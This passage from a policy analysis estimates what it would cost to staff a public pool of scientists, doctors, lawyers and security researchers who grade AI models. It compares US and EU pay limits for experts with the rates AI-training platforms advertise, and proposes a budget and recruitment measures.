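US federal pay is far below what AI companies pay engineers. Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 a year. Most federal staff are on the General Schedule, which is capped at $197,200 in 2026, while a small number of senior posts are on the Executive Schedule, which reaches $253,100 (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, 2026). Senior scientists have their own scale, which reaches $228,000 (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, 2026). An engineer on the median salary who moved to the top of the General Schedule would take a pay cut of about 60%.

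A university virologist could instead do hourly contract work for companies that supply AI developers with expert labour. One of the largest is Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Its contractors write scoring guides and grade models' answers, which is much of what a pool's members would do. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and claims to pay them an average of $86 an hour, or about $2 million a day in total.

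Demand for this work is growing quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a rival of Mercor, now has annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million.

The thousand dollars an hour in the Advisor Perspectives headline is far from typical. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a usual range of $75 to $200 for expert-level work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, lists some of the higher advertised rates. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers far more posts and gives each platform's median advertised rate, calculated from listings in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

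| Field | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Median of $90; $37 at the platform Invisible, $114 at AfterQuery | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Red teaming | Median of $90; $50 at Mercor, $150 at AfterQuery | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 at Invisible, $180 at Handshake | AITraining.jobs |
| Software | $30 to $110, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |
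| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Law | $20 to $141, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |

Pay often depends more on the platform than on the field, so there is no single market rate for a doctor or a lawyer. These are also advertised rates, and a job board has some interest in making the work look well paid. Still, $90 an hour is a reasonable estimate for a scientist. One listing, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, is for work close to what a pool would do. Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour to someone who can design and review tests of how well models interpret mineral exploration data.

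At $90 an hour, a full federal working year of 2,087 hours would pay about $188,000. This is below the General Schedule's pay limit, so the limit would not stop an agency from matching the typical offer to a scientist, although it does make AI engineers unaffordable.

### What public bodies pay

American agencies have a lower pay cap for outside experts than for regular staff. Under OPM's guidance, agencies may not pay appointed experts and consultants more per day than the top General Schedule rate, excluding local supplements, unless a statute allows it. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists that maximum as $629.84 a day, or about $79 an hour for an eight-hour day, and its lowest rate as $348.56 a day, or about $44 an hour. NIST normally suggests starting at the bottom of a grade, but it can justify a higher rate with evidence of what the expert earns in the private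 sector.

The pay limit depends on the type of appointment, because special government employee status has no pay scale of its own. If NIST appointed a toxicologist as a consultant, she could earn at most $79 an hour. If it used the Schedule A category for university faculty and put her on the General Schedule in an expensive city, local supplements could raise her pay to about $94 an hour. An agency could therefore pay more than the $90 median under existing law by choosing a different type of appointment.

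The EU is less generous. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members of the Scientific Panel are paid only when the Commission appoints them as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" but gives no figure, referring to the Commission's general rules, notably Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation. CINEA's *Experts*, a page by the EU agency for climate and infrastructure projects, puts the maximum for experts hired under that article at €450 a day. The European Commission's *Contracts* lists €450 as the standard daily rate, plus travel, €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for other expenses.

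The panel's rate is therefore probably €450 a day, or about €56 an hour. That would match the $90 an hour that American platforms typically offer a scientist only if the euro were worth $1.60.

The unpaid work may matter more than the rate. The European Commission told applicants to expect regular meetings, preparation for them and commenting on drafts, but the regulation reimburses members' travel and not their time. It also does not require the Commission to pay for a qualified alert that members prepare on their own initiative. If three members spent ten days each on an alert, they would together give up €13,500 at the standard rate. Few professors would suppress a warning over their share of that, but someone with a heavy teaching load might never start preparing one. The pay rule thus favours work requested by the AI Office over the unrequested work that gives the panel most of its value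 as a watchdog.

Paying members for their time would be cheap. Four days of meetings a year for all 60 members would cost €108,000, and 15 days a year of task work by each member would add €405,000.

The Commission pays for some remote work by the task. Its *Guidance note — Methodology for expert fees for remote evaluation and ethics review* divides a working day into ten units of €45 and assigns each task the number of units it should normally take. An AI evaluator could pay for grading the same way. An answer that should take two hours to grade would be worth two and a half units, or €112.50. This makes the cost of a study predictable, but an expert who spends an extra hour checking a doubtful reaction earns nothing for it. The evaluator would have to pay extra for difficult cases or risk hasty grades.

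### A budget for 100 experts

A pool of 100 domain experts who each work 15 eight-hour days a year would provide 1,500 days, or 12,000 hours. If each grading takes two hours, that is enough to grade the attack plans in Amazon's trial about twice. The table shows what this work would cost at the federal limit for consultants, at the platforms' median of $90 an hour, and at $180 an hour, the median rate Handshake advertises for medicine.

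The other costs rest on assumptions:

- Each expert receives a retainer of $2,000 a year, a little more than three days' pay at the federal limit.
- Four permanent staff recruit members, check their interests and handle bookings, at $200,000 each including benefits and office costs.
- Every member travels to one joint exercise a year, at $1,500 each.
- Fifteen members hold Top Secret clearances, at about $7,300 each in the first year.

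| Yearly cost | Federal limit ($629.84 a day) | Median platform rate ($720 a day) | High platform rate ($1,440 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1,500 days | $944,760 | $1,080,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Retainers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Permanent staff | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Travel | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Clearances | $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Total | $2,204,760 | $2,340,000 | $3,420,000 |

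Paying the median platform rate instead of the federal limit adds $135,240, or about 6% of the total. The actual difference is smaller, because the agency would pay the employer's share of payroll tax for its appointees, roughly $70,000 in all, whereas American contractors generally pay that share themselves.

The pool would be a serious expense for NIST's testing unit, taking 22% of its $10 million annual budget at the federal limit and 34% at the high platform rate. Britain's institute has about eight times as much money and would spend around 3% of it on a pool at the median rate. The enlarged American unit that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would spend between 1.5% and 3.5% of its budget. A year of the pool would cost slightly more than Mercor, a supplier to AI developers, says it pays its contractors in a day.

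The cost of a day of expert work depends more on how much the members work than on their hourly rate. At the median rate, a day costs $1,560 if members work 15 days each. If they worked only five days each, the fixed costs would stay the same and a day would cost $3,240. A pool that served several evaluators would be more likely to keep its members busy. One that served only NIST's unit should probably start with 30 or 40 people.

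### The cost of turning down other work

An expert would earn about $9,450 for 15 days of work at the federal limit and $10,800 at the median platform rate. Few people with a university salary would refuse to join over that $1,350 difference.

She could lose much more through the pool's conflict-of-interest rules. Angelo reports that some Mercor contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. Ten hours a week for 50 weeks at Mercor's average rate comes to $43,000. If the pool barred its members from paid work for developers and their suppliers, someone with that income would give it up for less than $12,000 in pay and retainer.

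Platform work could create a conflict of interest even though a contractor for Mercor has no direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. Advisor Perspectives describes the work as secret and covered by strict confidentiality agreements, so a pool could have trouble finding out which developer's model a member had been training and which models she shouldn't evaluate. A complete ban on platform work during membership would be easier to enforce.

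The pool would lose fewer suitable recruits to the ban than the size of this market suggests, because it would not want many of the platforms' contractors anyway. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find work in their field. Some of them would make good graders. But a professor who has run a virology laboratory for 15 years already has a salary and little spare time. She may never have considered platform work, so she would lose nothing under the ban.

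### Ways to narrow the gap

Congress could remove the American limit on pay for outside experts with a short clause in a spending bill, because OPM's rule doesn't apply where a statute allows higher pay. The clause could, for example, let evaluation units pay up to the top of the pay scale for senior scientists, which would raise the maximum to about $874 a day, or $109 an hour. If the pool paid that rate for all 1,500 days, its costs would rise by about $366,000 a year.

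Agencies already have ways to pay full-time staff more. Mahmood lists awards of up to $10,000 a year, or $25,000 with OPM's approval, and bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval. An employee's total pay still may not exceed the top of the Executive Schedule, now $253,100, unless OPM grants "critical position pay". Mahmood also suggests copying a Pentagon programme for "Highly Qualified Experts", so that an agency could hire up to 20 AI specialists outside the normal pay range. These measures make sense for engineers on permanent staff but offer little to a chemist who works 15 days a year.

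Employers could also top up their staff's federal pay, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for their emergency reserve. For an engineer who earns $500,000 a year, the difference between her usual pay and the consultant limit is nearly $1,300 a day, or about $19,300 for 15 days. A developer that covered the difference would be paying someone who judges its own or its competitors' models, so an evaluation pool should refuse top-ups from developers and their suppliers. A university's top-up would usually be harmless, provided the money did not come from a developer's grant.

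Buying out teaching suits academics better, because it gives them time. A course with three hours of classes a week for 15 weeks takes perhaps 120 hours including preparation and marking, or 15 eight-hour days. The pool could pay the university perhaps $10,000 for a replacement lecturer, and the professor would do her pool work without giving up her evenings. However, universities plan teaching months ahead, while evaluators may get 30 days' notice of a new model. Buy-outs would work for writing questions and attending exercises, but less well for testing a model just before its release.

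A retainer on top of a standby contract would help with urgent work if members promised something specific in return. For $2,000 a year, a member might agree to answer within two days and keep one week free each quarter. She could still refuse work, so the pool would need several people in each field. The pool could also stop paying the retainer after two refusals, which would keep its list of available members accurate.

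Helping members earn credit towards promotion would cost a pool almost nothing. Much evaluation work is confidential, and a professor cannot easily show a promotion committee a benchmark that nobody outside government has seen. Contractors on the platforms have the same problem, so a pool that solved it could offer something the platforms do not. The Commission publishes an annual list of the experts who evaluate its funding proposals without revealing who assessed which proposal. A pool could publish a similar list of members who don't object. It could also write to their universities about the amount and quality of their work, and name them as authors when a benchmark is old enough to publish.

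Some experts would work for nothing. The US Department of the Interior (2024) reproduces a federal rule that lets advisory committee members and consultants serve unpaid if they agree in writing beforehand. The US Department of Commerce accepts unpaid service only from people with special qualifications or a special interest in the work, and only for part-time or intermittent work over a few weeks. Fifteen days a year might fit those conditions. But relying on volunteers would be a mistake, because it favours people whose employers will pay for their time, and developers have the most to gain from doing so.

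### Would people serve for less?

The EU's panel is the best evidence that a pool could pay enough. Hundreds of people applied, knowing that the European Commission would pay for only part of the work, and it filled all 60 places. Several members could earn far more at a developer. The evidence is therefore strongest for AI researchers, even though public bodies find them the hardest group to pay enough. People who would not take a government salary may accept a part-time seat, because they keep their main income and give up only a few days.

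Recruiters for the panel appealed to motives other than money. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, an online post encouraging researchers to apply, stressed visibility and credentials for policy work and noted that members could continue their own research. These rewards suit someone who studies AI risk. They would matter less to a toxicologist whose colleagues have never heard of the AI Office, and grading 40 answers in private gives any expert little visibility.

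The Commission's wider use of experts is more relevant to her. It hires scientists to assess research proposals at the same €450 a day, usually for no more than 15 days a year, and an expert may normally earn up to €90,000 over four years, according to the European Commission. The workload is close to the pool's, so a public body can run such a system at a modest rate. But scientists who assess proposals also learn what wins grants, which may be worth more to them than the fee, and they wouldn't get that benefit from grading a chatbot's laboratory advice.

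SecureBio paid biologists a flat fee of $200 a task for its benchmark of molecular biology tasks. This worked out at about $39 an hour, below the bottom of NIST's scale. The biologists seem not to have done their best work. Low pay may be one reason, but the tasks also suited programmers better, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The US Tech Force attracted many applicants, but this is limited evidence that a pool could attract the experts it needs, because the Tech Force recruits from a field with many thousands of qualified people. A pool might need five toxicologists who know nerve agents, and the country may have only a few dozen suitable people. If all of them declined, ten thousand applications from recent graduates would not help.

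An evaluator could find out fairly cheaply what such people want. It could ask 120 qualified scientists to do the same two days of grading, randomly offering a third of them no pay, a third $630 a day and a third $1,440 a day. It would then compare how many accepted, how senior they were and how many planted errors they caught. If all 120 accepted, the fees would come to about $166,000. A nonprofit would have to run the trial, since an American agency could not normally offer the highest rate. The nonprofit should also ask people who refused a one-line question about why. If most said they had no time, the pool should spend its money on teaching buy-outs before raising its daily rate.

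### Where a public pool could compete

A pool could probably compete for virologists, microbiologists, plant pathologists, toxicologists and most chemists. The platforms' median rate for science work is only $11 an hour above the consultant limit, and a Schedule A appointment can close the gap. Many of these scientists have secure jobs, so interesting work, some credit for it and relief from teaching may matter more to them than another $10 an hour.

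The hourly comparison looks worse for physicists, since the $170 offer for condensed matter specialists is more than twice the federal limit for consultants. But evaluators mostly need people who understand radiation and nuclear materials, and many of these specialists work at federally funded laboratories. The pool could borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act while they kept their normal salaries, so the consultant limit would not apply.

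Academic physicians could treat the work much as other professors do. But a specialist in private practice who cancels a day of appointments would lose far more than $630, and she could instead earn $180 an hour in the evening on the better platforms. A medical pool should rely on teaching hospitals, retired doctors and short remote tasks, or get permission to pay more.

Practising lawyers would be even harder to recruit. At $400 an hour, a civil rights attorney earns about five times the federal limit. Law professors and retired judges might join at a public rate, and some practising lawyers would work for free. But a government that wanted a large panel of current specialists in, say, securities law would have to pay them about the market rate.

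Security researchers fall between the scientists and the AI engineers. A public pool could afford the $90 median for red teaming and most of the advertised rates for software work. These rates are for people who can follow a test plan and write decent code. The few who can find a new way past a frontier model's safeguards are worth much more to a developer, which can offer them a permanent job and shares.

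A pool could not compete for frontier AI engineers on pay, although the EU's experience suggests that some would give it a few days a year. O'Brien and colleagues note that many also hold shares or options they would not want to sell for a short appointment. These engineers belong on permanent staff, with special pay. Mahmood's 20 specialists would cost $10 million a year at $500,000 each, which is the entire current budget of NIST's testing unit. The 100 domain experts, including their retainers, clearances and support staff, would cost less than five of those engineers.
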